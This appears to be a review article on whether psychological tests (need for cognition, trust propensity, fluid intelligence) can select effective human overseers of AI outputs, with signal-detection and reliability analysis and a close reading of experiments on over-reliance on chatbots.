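# Choosing people to oversee AI: what psychological tests can and cannot predict

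## What overseers of AI do and how tests are used to choose people

An overseer of an AI system is someone an organisation assigns to check the system's outputs and to correct, reject or escalate them. Organisations appoint overseers because AI systems make mistakes and, in the European Union, also because the AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems. Some people let far more wrong outputs through than others do. Organisations might therefore use psychological tests to choose overseers, much as air forces have long used them to choose pilots.

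A dermatologist might read a case and settle on an answer, then see an AI tool's suggestion and the sources it cites before making the final decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, put 46 physicians in this position, with 16 exam-style questions each and 736 decisions in all. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the tool. After seeing its answer, physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

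Overseers are needed for cases in which the tool is wrong and the human knows better. There were 48 such cases, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them. Their choice depended largely on whether they thought the tool's citations supported its answer. They kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no cited source supported the tool, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to. These were exam questions; with a real patient, giving up a correct answer can mean that a specialist approves treatment for the wrong disease.

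Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance. Under-reliance, which is rejecting a correct output, was also common. In 61 of the 171 cases in which the physician began wrong and the tool was right, the physician did not accept the correction. An employer who selects people only for their suspicion could easily make under-reliance more common.

Experience is an obvious criterion for choosing overseers, and in one experiment it gave substantial but incomplete protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who therefore still got more than half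 of those mammograms wrong. To do better, an employer has to select for something else or change the job.

### Kinds of oversight role

People who oversee AI do more than check single outputs as they arrive. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The framework, which came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, separates at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, somebody can halt, change or override an individual output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together. For example, a system designer might notice over many cases that a model's performance has drifted and have it retrained.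 Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, so a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the model be retrained. One person can work in several layers. For example, a radiologist who corrects an error may also report the pattern to the people who can fix it.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, divides the roles differently, into "first-degree" overseers, who can still influence the initial decision, and "second-degree" overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. A claims officer who approves or refuses an AI recommendation before the insurer pays is a first-degree overseer, and a colleague who audits last month's payments from the logs is a second-degree overseer.

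The evidence on psychological traits covers only a small part of real-time, first-degree oversight work. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured all three of the traits at issue here and gave people seven reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that they could consult or ignore. Each person judged one answer at a time, and nobody had appointed them to check anything. By Gaube and colleagues' definition, oversight "does not arise incidentally", and an organisation has to designate and train the people who do it. It is an open question whether a trait that helps with a puzzle also helps a designer spot slow drift on a dashboard. Gaube and colleagues' framework deals mainly with real-time oversight, and they accept that this may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, in which case there would be no point in screening people for it.

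### What a test can supply and what the employer must

A well-chosen person can still fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the choice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** some action open to the overseer would avert the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the remedy.
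- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on that action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

Each comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

An overseer's causal power comes mostly from the authority, tools and time that the employer provides. A stop button that does not work, or an organisation that ignores objections by default, leaves the overseer with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, and no test score makes up for that. Sterz and colleagues allow that domain expertise sometimes adds a little causal power, so a knowledge exam is somewhat relevant.

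Tests have the most to offer on epistemic access, but they cover only part of it. Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into the availability of the relevant cues, their detection and their interpretation. Availability depends on whoever builds the interface and sets the workload. Detection and interpretation depend partly on the person, so reasoning ability, a liking for effortful thought and a moderate level of trust probably matter, although this is an inference from the framework rather than a finding. Sterz and colleagues mention cognitive abilities and the propensity to trust automation as individual factors that deserve discussion. But they include none of the three traits when they map individual factors onto the four conditions. They use training, domain expertise, conscientiousness, exhaustion, motivation and automation bias (the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace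 one's own checking).

Self-control and fitting intentions depend partly on the person and partly on the job. Conscientiousness, which questionnaires measure, should support both. But Sterz and colleagues illustrate lost self-control with a person monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. If normal people cannot do the job, choosing among them more carefully is the wrong solution. The job can also undermine fitting intentions. A manager who must both invite the best candidates and police the fairness of the hiring tool has conflicting duties, whatever the manager's character.

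Overseers can also judge a case correctly and still follow the AI's error. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found that radiology residents changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases where they had correctly categorised the finding and the AI's risk estimate was wrong. A reasoning test is aimed at reaching the correct judgement, which these residents had already done.

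According to the same account, a person who has all three of causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An employer who withholds any of these cannot fairly blame a missed error on the overseer or on the test used to select them.

### The three traits and their scales

**Need for cognition** is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the standard questionnaire in 1982. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) reports that Cacioppo and Petty wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university faculty from assembly line workers. An 18-item version followed, and the 2018 paper cut it to six. PsyToolkit, an online library of psychological tests, gives the wording on its page *need for cognition ncs6*.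 Respondents rate on a five-point scale how characteristic of them each statement is. Examples are "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking is not my idea of fun."

Applicants for a job that consists of careful checking can see which answers the employer wants. Even in anonymous online samples, with nothing at stake, Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found a correlation of about .22 between need for cognition scores and a measure of people's tendency to give socially approved answers. Applicants have a much stronger reason to give such answers.

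**Trust propensity** is a person's general readiness to trust, or to trust machines, before encountering a particular system. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) distinguishes it from the belief that a specific system is dependable and from the intention to rely on that system in a specific situation. The study used 669 online participants to build a short scale that measures only propensity, and it confirmed the scale's structure in a second sample. Other instruments mix propensity with trust in a specific system. The 19 items in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) include "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", which any applicant could answer, and "The system works reliably", which makes sense only to someone who has used the system. Items like the second measure current trust, which changes with experience.

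The distinction affects how well the main experiments apply to hiring. Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with three items, which participants answered after the puzzles. By then, many had used an assistant that was wrong about half the time, so their scores may reflect that experience as well as any lasting disposition. An employer would have to ask candidates before they started working with the AI.

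**Fluid intelligence** is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and timed tests measure it. In a matrix test, the candidate sees a grid of patterns with one piece missing and picks the piece that completes it. A short verbal-numeric test might ask which number continues the series 2, 5, 11, 23. (The answer is 47, because each number is double the previous one plus one.) Shaw and Nave used a verbal-numeric test from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British adults. It has 13 questions and a two-minute limit. Candidates cannot fake a high score on these tests as they can on a questionnaire, but they can practise, or get help if nobody is watching.

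The three measures overlap little. In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, the correlations among them and a fourth questionnaire, on the need for definite answers, were between −.19 and .18. Someone who enjoys thinking is not necessarily good at it or wary of machines, so an employer could not use one test as a substitute for the others.

### How a test score predicts work

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two rankings or sets of scores move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. In an example with invented figures, an insurer gives five new claims overseers a reasoning test at hiring and again a month later. Over the next six months, it mixes 20 outputs it knows are wrong, called seeded errors, in with the real outputs and counts how many each person catches.

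| Overseer | Score at hiring | Score a month later | Seeded errors caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The two columns of test scores correlate at .80. That is the test's reliability, how consistently it ranks the same people when they repeat it. The score at hiring correlates with errors caught at .30. That is its predictive validity, the correlation between a score at selection and later performance in the job. The best scorer, E, did well, but so did A, whom the test ranked last, and D was a disappointment. (Catching errors is also only half of good performance, since an overseer who rejects everything catches them all; telling wrong outputs from right ones and being quick to reject are separate things.)

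A test with a validity of .30 is useful across many hires but nearly useless for judging one person. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people who score above the median will also perform above the median, compared with 50 by chance. To have a good chance of distinguishing a true correlation of .30 from zero, an employer needs records on about 85 overseers, which a small team will never have. A small team must therefore rely on evidence from elsewhere, and its case for using the test then depends on how closely the task studied resembles its own.

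Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the performance measure)

The UK Biobank reasoning test illustrates how unreliable measurement lowers the correlation an employer observes. Fawns-Ritchie and Deary (2020), in *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, cite a correlation of .65 between two sittings about four years apart, long enough that ageing could have lowered it. *Associations of cognitive performance with cardiovascular magnetic resonance phenotypes* gives the test's internal consistency, the degree to which its 13 questions agree with one another, as .62. If reasoning ability truly correlates at .50 with catching errors, and the count of errors caught has a reliability of .60, the employer will observe a correlation of .50 × √(.65 × .60), or about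 .31. A perfectly reliable count would raise this to .40 at most, because the employer still has to hire on the scores people actually get. Longer testing helps more. In Fawns-Ritchie and Deary's study, single UK Biobank tests had an average correlation of .53 with established tests of the same ability, but the correlation was .83 when each set was pooled into one measure of general ability.

To establish that a test has predictive validity, researchers have to compare people's scores from before they start the job with a record of their later work. Agreement with another test of the same ability is not enough, nor is a correlation between a trait and performance measured on the same day, as in an experiment like Shaw and Nave's.

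An employer with more applicants than real-time oversight jobs therefore needs to know whether choosing people with high need for cognition, high fluid intelligence and lower trust propensity would let fewer wrong outputs through without causing many more right ones to be rejected. The employer also needs to know whether the difference would be large enough to justify the cost of testing, and whether it would persist after a year or two of working with the AI.

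## Defining and measuring good oversight

An overseer who rejects everything has an over-reliance rate of zero, and the organisation might as well switch the AI off.

Few people go that far, but people who rarely over-rely on AI can still have poor judgement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In 13% of cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and people resisted the bad advice 80% of the time. In another 21%, the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and people accepted the correction only 34% of the time. Per 100 cases, sticking to their own view therefore kept about 10 right answers but made them miss about 14 others.

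What counts as good oversight depends on what an organisation wants from it. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards. Handover means a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means stopping the wrong outputs and leaving the right ones alone, ideally well enough that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. An overseer who rejects every output might look like an excellent error detector but could never achieve synergy.

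### Error detection as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone has sounded. In oversight the "signal" is an error in the AI's output, and each decision has one of four results:

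| | Overseer rejects the output | Overseer accepts the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit | Miss (over-reliance) |
| **Output is right** | False alarm (under-reliance) | Correct acceptance |

(Textbooks call the last cell a "correct rejection", because the observer rightly denies that there is a signal. That name would be hopelessly confusing here, since the overseer has accepted something.)

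The theory assumes that every output leaves the overseer with some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but there is overlap: a sound decision on an insurance claim may look odd, and a bad one may look fine. The overseer rejects whatever exceeds a certain level of doubt, the rejection threshold. Langer and colleagues use the term response bias for the tendency to report an error given the same evidence. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, define it as the distance between the averages of the two distributions, and its usual symbol is d′ ("d-prime"):

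d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Someone who rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 90% of right ones has a d′ of 0, as does someone who rejects 10% of each, because neither can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together but leaves d′ unchanged if the two curves have the same width.

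The formula fails for an overseer with a perfect record, because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people told AI teammates from human ones, uses a common fix. The fix replaces the hit rate with (hits + 0.5) ÷ (number of signals + 1) and adjusts the false-alarm rate the same way. An overseer who catches 20 errors out of 20 then has a hit rate of .976.

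The same calculation gives a rough sensitivity (d′) of about 0.4 for the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who refused wrong advice 80% of the time and right advice 66% of the time. For the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, d′ is about 0.7. Both figures are low, though they cover only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Berger and colleagues fitted their own signal detection model and concluded that people cannot distinguish right from wrong advice well enough and also rely on advice too little overall.

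Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where somebody must first decide what counts as an error. A hiring tool could shortlist men and women at equal rates and still reject a larger share of the qualified women than of the qualified men. If an overseer flags this, the employer's chosen standard of fairness determines whether the flag is a hit or a false alarm. Less data is also available. According to Jakob (2026), researchers have often described detecting discrimination in these terms without doing the analysis, and Jakob's work on gender discrimination is a first step towards it.

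### Two overseers compared

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and two overseers each check every output.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (of 50) | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 20 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 190 | 19 |
| Hit rate | .80 | .60 |
| False alarm rate | .20 | .02 |
| d′ | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 800 | 961 |

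A's sensitivity is z(.80) − z(.20) = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and B's is z(.60) − z(.02) = 0.25 + 2.05 = 2.30. So A over-relies half as often as B but is worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

A lets through 10 fewer wrong outputs but needlessly rejects 171 more right ones, so the employer should prefer A only if a miss does more harm than about 17 false alarms. If a needless rejection costs £10 of a colleague's time, a miss would have to cost more than £171. Missing a cancer would cost far more than that, while missing a small overpayment on an insurance claim would cost less.

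That comparison takes the two thresholds as fixed, which they need not be. If costs are all that matters, the overseer should reject an output whenever

chance that it is wrong > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss does as much harm as 19 false alarms, the overseer should reject any output with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Under the standard assumption of two bell curves of equal width, A uses almost exactly that threshold, while B waits until the chance is about 30%. If the employer told B to reject on less doubt, so that B also caught 40 of the 50 errors, B would reject about 68 correct outputs, compared with A's 190. So even where misses do much more harm than false alarms, B with new instructions is a better overseer than A.

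Real people may not adjust their threshold so precisely. But Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the influences on how overseers interpret what they see, so an employer who explains those downsides can probably shift the threshold somewhat. Sensitivity is harder to improve through instructions. A selection test is therefore much more useful if it finds people with high sensitivity than if it only finds people who reject a lot.

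This is a particular worry with trust, since a wary person might simply reject more of everything. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate than people who favoured automation. The higher accuracy is encouraging, but a greater willingness to reject could produce both results without any gain in sensitivity if many of the AI's suggestions are wrong and most people accept them too readily.

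Accuracy is also a poor guide when errors are rare. An overseer who approved all 1,000 outputs would be right 950 times, far more often than A and only slightly less often than B. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that human involvement tends to reduce the overall accuracy of AI-based decisions. One would expect this if many overseers resemble A. Accepting lower accuracy could still be worthwhile where misses do enough harm.

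### The measures researchers use

Most experiments on AI advice do not report d′. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance. The review lists five that reported over-reliance but not under-reliance. One of the five is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that people with low need for cognition over-rely more.

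Eight studies measured how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's, and eight measured how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. In the example above, B agrees with the AI 95% of the time and A 77% of the time. A manager who looked only at how often each person rejects the AI's answer would suspect B of rubber-stamping, although 30 of B's 49 rejections are justified, compared with 40 of A's 230.

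Raees and Papangelis sort the better measures into three "views" of reliance. Ten studies take the **traditional view**, which is based only on the final decision. These studies count misses and false alarms, as in signal detection, but usually don't combine them into a measure of sensitivity.

Ten more take the **appropriateness view**, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and it counts only the cases in which the two conflict:

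- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study scored 64% and 65% on these two measures, and the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets scored 34% and 80%. Together, the two scores show that the physicians were about equally good at both tasks, while the others mostly stuck to their own answers.

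Two studies use the **dominance view** from Cabitza and colleagues. It classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

The appropriateness view has an advantage for research on why people rely on AI. Someone who disagrees with a wrong output may have noticed the AI's error or may never have been inclined to agree, and final decisions alone don't show which. An employer has less reason to care about the difference, since the overseer stops the wrong output either way. Many overseers also never give an answer of their own before seeing the AI's. A claims officer who opens a file with the AI's recommendation already at the top can only accept or reject it, so hits and false alarms are the natural things to count.

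Published rates may not be comparable even when they have the same name. The over-reliance formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the harmful switches by all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. Under this formula, the 20% over-reliance rate from Berger and colleagues' figures becomes about 8%. It would fall further if the AI improved and the people stayed the same. Labels can also be misleading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which people judged listings from the German market with AI advice, reports all four cells of the signal detection table under names such as "corrective override" and "detrimental adherence". But its measure of "appropriate reliance" is the share of final decisions that match the experts' answer, which is accuracy.

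Twenty of the 22 studies also asked people for their impressions, such as how much they trusted the system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such answers do not necessarily show whether people rely on the system appropriately. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behaviour and not a feeling. They also point out that a language model's output can be partly correct. If a summary of a patient's file has nine accurate sentences and one false one, accepting it is not clearly right or wrong. An employer could score each sentence separately, or use seeded errors serious enough that nobody would dispute them.

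### How many errors a dependable score needs

An overseer's hit rate is an estimate, and it is imprecise when the test contains few errors. Its standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of errors. For someone whose true rate is 70%, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 seeded errors and about 5 with 100. With 20 errors, this person could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%. A colleague whose true rate is 80% would fail to outscore them about 29% of the time if each faced 20 errors, and about 6% of the time if each faced 100.

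False alarm rates are easier to estimate because there are many correct outputs. The shortage of errors limits how precisely we can estimate d′. Even after A and B have each reviewed 1,000 outputs, the gap of 0.6 between them has a standard error of about 0.3, so it could just about be due to chance.

A score's reliability for ranking people also depends on how much their true hit rates differ. The table below assumes an average hit rate of 70% and shows the score's reliability when the standard deviation of true rates is 10 percentage points and when it is 5.

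| Seeded errors | Standard error at a true rate of 70% | Reliability if people vary by 10 points | Reliability if people vary by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | .50 | .19 |
| 50 | 6 points | .71 | .38 |
| 100 | 5 points | .83 | .55 |
| 400 | 2 points | .95 | .83 |

An employer who has run a short test can estimate what a longer one would achieve with the Spearman–Brown formula. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give it in their work on tests that let candidates use AI:

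new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the test's current reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. Putting five times as many errors in the test raises its reliability from .50 to .83, as in the table.

These figures are optimistic, because they treat all errors as interchangeable. Peh and colleagues stress that a person's score on practical tasks depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get. If an employer tested someone on a hundred versions of the same invented citation, it would measure precisely how well they spot invented citations but learn little about how well they spot wrong dosages. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which tested more than 250 people over several days, found that a stable score may also require more than one session.

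Testing an overseer on 100 errors also takes a lot of work. If seeded errors make up 5% of what the overseer sees, they must review 2,000 outputs. That is manageable for a claims team over several months, but much harder in a test for applicants. Raising the share of errors would save time but change the task, since people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Systemic oversight is even harder to measure, because an overseer who watches for a decline in the AI's performance gets perhaps one chance at a hit per decline. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses when 60 people first reported a problem with a decision aid that lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points of accuracy without warning. The condition with no loss lets researchers count false alarms. But the analysis uses up to 100 trials to observe at most one first report,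 so a dependable score for one person would take a very large number of trials.

### Why robust effects can rank people poorly

An experiment may show beyond doubt that wrong AI advice misleads people on average and still be nearly useless for finding out who is most easily misled. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain why. An average effect is easiest to replicate when everybody reacts in much the same way. Reliability depends on people reacting differently:

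reliability = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + measurement error)

The full formula also includes any general shift between sessions in the denominator. Experimenters have spent decades refining tasks that affect everyone alike, which has removed the differences between people that a selection test needs.

Hedge and colleagues gave seven classic tasks to three groups of students, 154 people in all, and repeated them about three weeks later. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and are slower when, for example, the word "red" appears in blue. Every laboratory in one large replication project reproduced this effect, but its reliability across the two sessions was only .60 in one group and .66 in another. In another task, people see a large letter made up of small letters and recognise the large one faster. That effect was robust in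 every session, but its reliability was 0. The students' answers to a questionnaire on impulsiveness had reliabilities between .70 and .91.

Subtracting one score from another makes reliability worse, because it removes much of what distinguishes one person from another and keeps the noise. In a task where people report the direction of an arrow among distracting arrows, reaction times had reliabilities of .74 without conflict and .66 with it. The difference between the two, which is the effect researchers care about, had a reliability of only .40 in the same group. Studies of AI advice often use difference scores, such as a person's accuracy with the AI minus their accuracy without it.

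Low reliability is not inevitable. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, argues that the reliability paradox is not a real paradox, because the strength of an average effect and the reliability of individual scores are mathematically independent. He adds that nobody knows whether robust effects usually come with unreliable scores, since the studies that found this mostly chose tasks scored by subtraction. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned two such tasks so that people had to process the conflicting information, and got reliable individual scores from fewer than 100 trials per task. However, on Krajcsi's account, the same test is less reliable in a more uniform group. This matters for employers because a team of trained radiologists is probably more uniform than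 the volunteers in an online experiment.

Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between a trait and oversight performance. Suppose need for cognition truly correlates at .50 with the ability to catch errors, and the questionnaire has a reliability of .80. With 100 seeded errors per person and true hit rates that vary by 10 points, researchers would observe a correlation of about .41 and need about 45 people to have a good chance of detecting it. With 20 errors per person, the correlation would fall to about .32, and they would need about 76 people. If true hit rates vary by only 5 points, 20 errors would give a correlation of about .20, and they would need about 200 people. A small study that finds no link between a trait and over-reliance may therefore have measured over-reliance too crudely to detect one.

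Researchers can also correct an observed correlation to estimate the true one. In Hedge and colleagues' data, this raised the correlation between two tests of the ability to stop an action from .52 to .90, but they caution that the corrected figure is only an estimate.

In Shaw and Nave's seven puzzles, each person could encounter only three or four wrong answers from the chatbot. Averaged over many participants, that is enough to show how often people follow a faulty chatbot, but it is too few to measure one person's hit rate precisely. If that person's true hit rate is 70%, an estimate based on four errors has a standard error of 23 percentage points.

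## What the cognitive surrender experiments found about three traits

The most direct evidence on need for cognition, trust in AI and fluid intelligence comes from Shaw and Nave, who measured all three in people using a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. People who enjoyed thinking less, trusted AI more or reasoned less well were more easily misled. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, an interview with both researchers, Nave said that an employee who only passes on what the AI produces adds nothing, so the tendency to defer to it is something "companies would want to consider before they're hiring somebody".

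Nave was talking about the tendency itself, which an employer could observe by giving candidates some AI outputs to check. It is much less clear whether two short questionnaires and a two-minute reasoning test can predict that tendency.

Shaw and Nave define **cognitive surrender** as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps thinking. To separate the two, they looked at the trials in which a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Participants followed the chatbot in 73.2% of these trials, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. Participants overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7%, which counted as offloading, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly in the other 7.1%. Shaw and Nave did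 not observe how closely participants scrutinized the answers, so a person who thought hard about a wrong answer and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. The experiments therefore measured over-reliance, and the lack of thought is an interpretation.

### The three experiments

Each participant answered seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Shaw and Nave used reworded puzzles because many people have seen the originals.

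Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one to the current puzzle, at random, with a short justification. It behaved normally on any other subject.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory, where 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not. In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. Everyone in Studies 2 and 3 answered one puzzle without the chatbot. The pooled analysis adds an online sample of 81 and covers 1,372 people and 9,593 trials.

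| Correct answers | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include trials in which people never opened the chatbot. These made up nearly half of the trials in Study 1. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

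The 79.8% probably includes many errors that people would have made without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one that already tempts people. People without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted it would have done as well alone as that group, the chatbot added roughly 26 errors per 100 consultations in which it was wrong. The true number may be lower, since people who ask for help are probably the ones who are stuck. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so they cannot say which errors it caused.

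The chatbot clearly caused some overconfidence. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave stressed that people whose chatbot gave wrong answers did worse than people without a chatbot, but were more confident. Average confidence in Study 1 was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings did not differ significantly between trials where the chatbot was right and trials where it was wrong. An overseer who checks only when unsure would miss a lot of errors.

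The rates at which people rejected right and wrong advice give a rough sensitivity (d′) for each group, in the trials where people consulted the chatbot:

| | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.3 |
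| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.2 |

With incentives and feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often and right advice less often. They became better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious, though they still followed wrong advice more often than not. Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two conditions at random, so the improvement came from the incentives and feedback rather than from differences between the people. Any gain from screening should be compared with this improvement.

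Shaw and Nave combined the money with the feedback, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two. Other experiments suggest that feedback had the larger effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

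Money seems to have less effect without feedback. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films and offered them advice from an AI that was almost always wrong. In one experiment, paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one cut requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised correct answers from 11% to 16%. The comparison is loose because few people knew the answers to begin with, so better motivation could not help them much.

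Oddly, people under the time limit in Study 2 followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, perhaps because the wrong answer agreed with their first instinct. But the difference was not statistically significant, and running out of time may have counted as rejecting the advice.

### How much each trait mattered

Shaw and Nave report the trait effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Across all the studies, the odds of a correct answer were 16.07 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. This ratio measures how much people's performance depended on the chatbot's.

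For each trait, a second odds ratio gives the factor by which the gap changes when a person scores one standard deviation higher. For trust it is 2.81, so someone one standard deviation above average has a gap of about 16.07 × 2.81, or 45. Because odds ratios multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms. The natural logarithm of 2.81 is 1.03 and that of 16.07 is 2.78, so one standard deviation of trust widens the gap by about 37% on the log scale. By the same calculation, one standard deviation of need for cognition narrows the gap by about 7%, and one of fluid intelligence by about 13%.

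This calculation is valid only if all the figures come from comparable models. Shaw and Nave used logistic models throughout, standardised the trait scores, and described the trait ratios as changes in the gap, as the calculation requires. However, the main text does not make clear whether they entered the three traits into one model together, or whether the 16.07 came from that same model, so the percentages are approximate.

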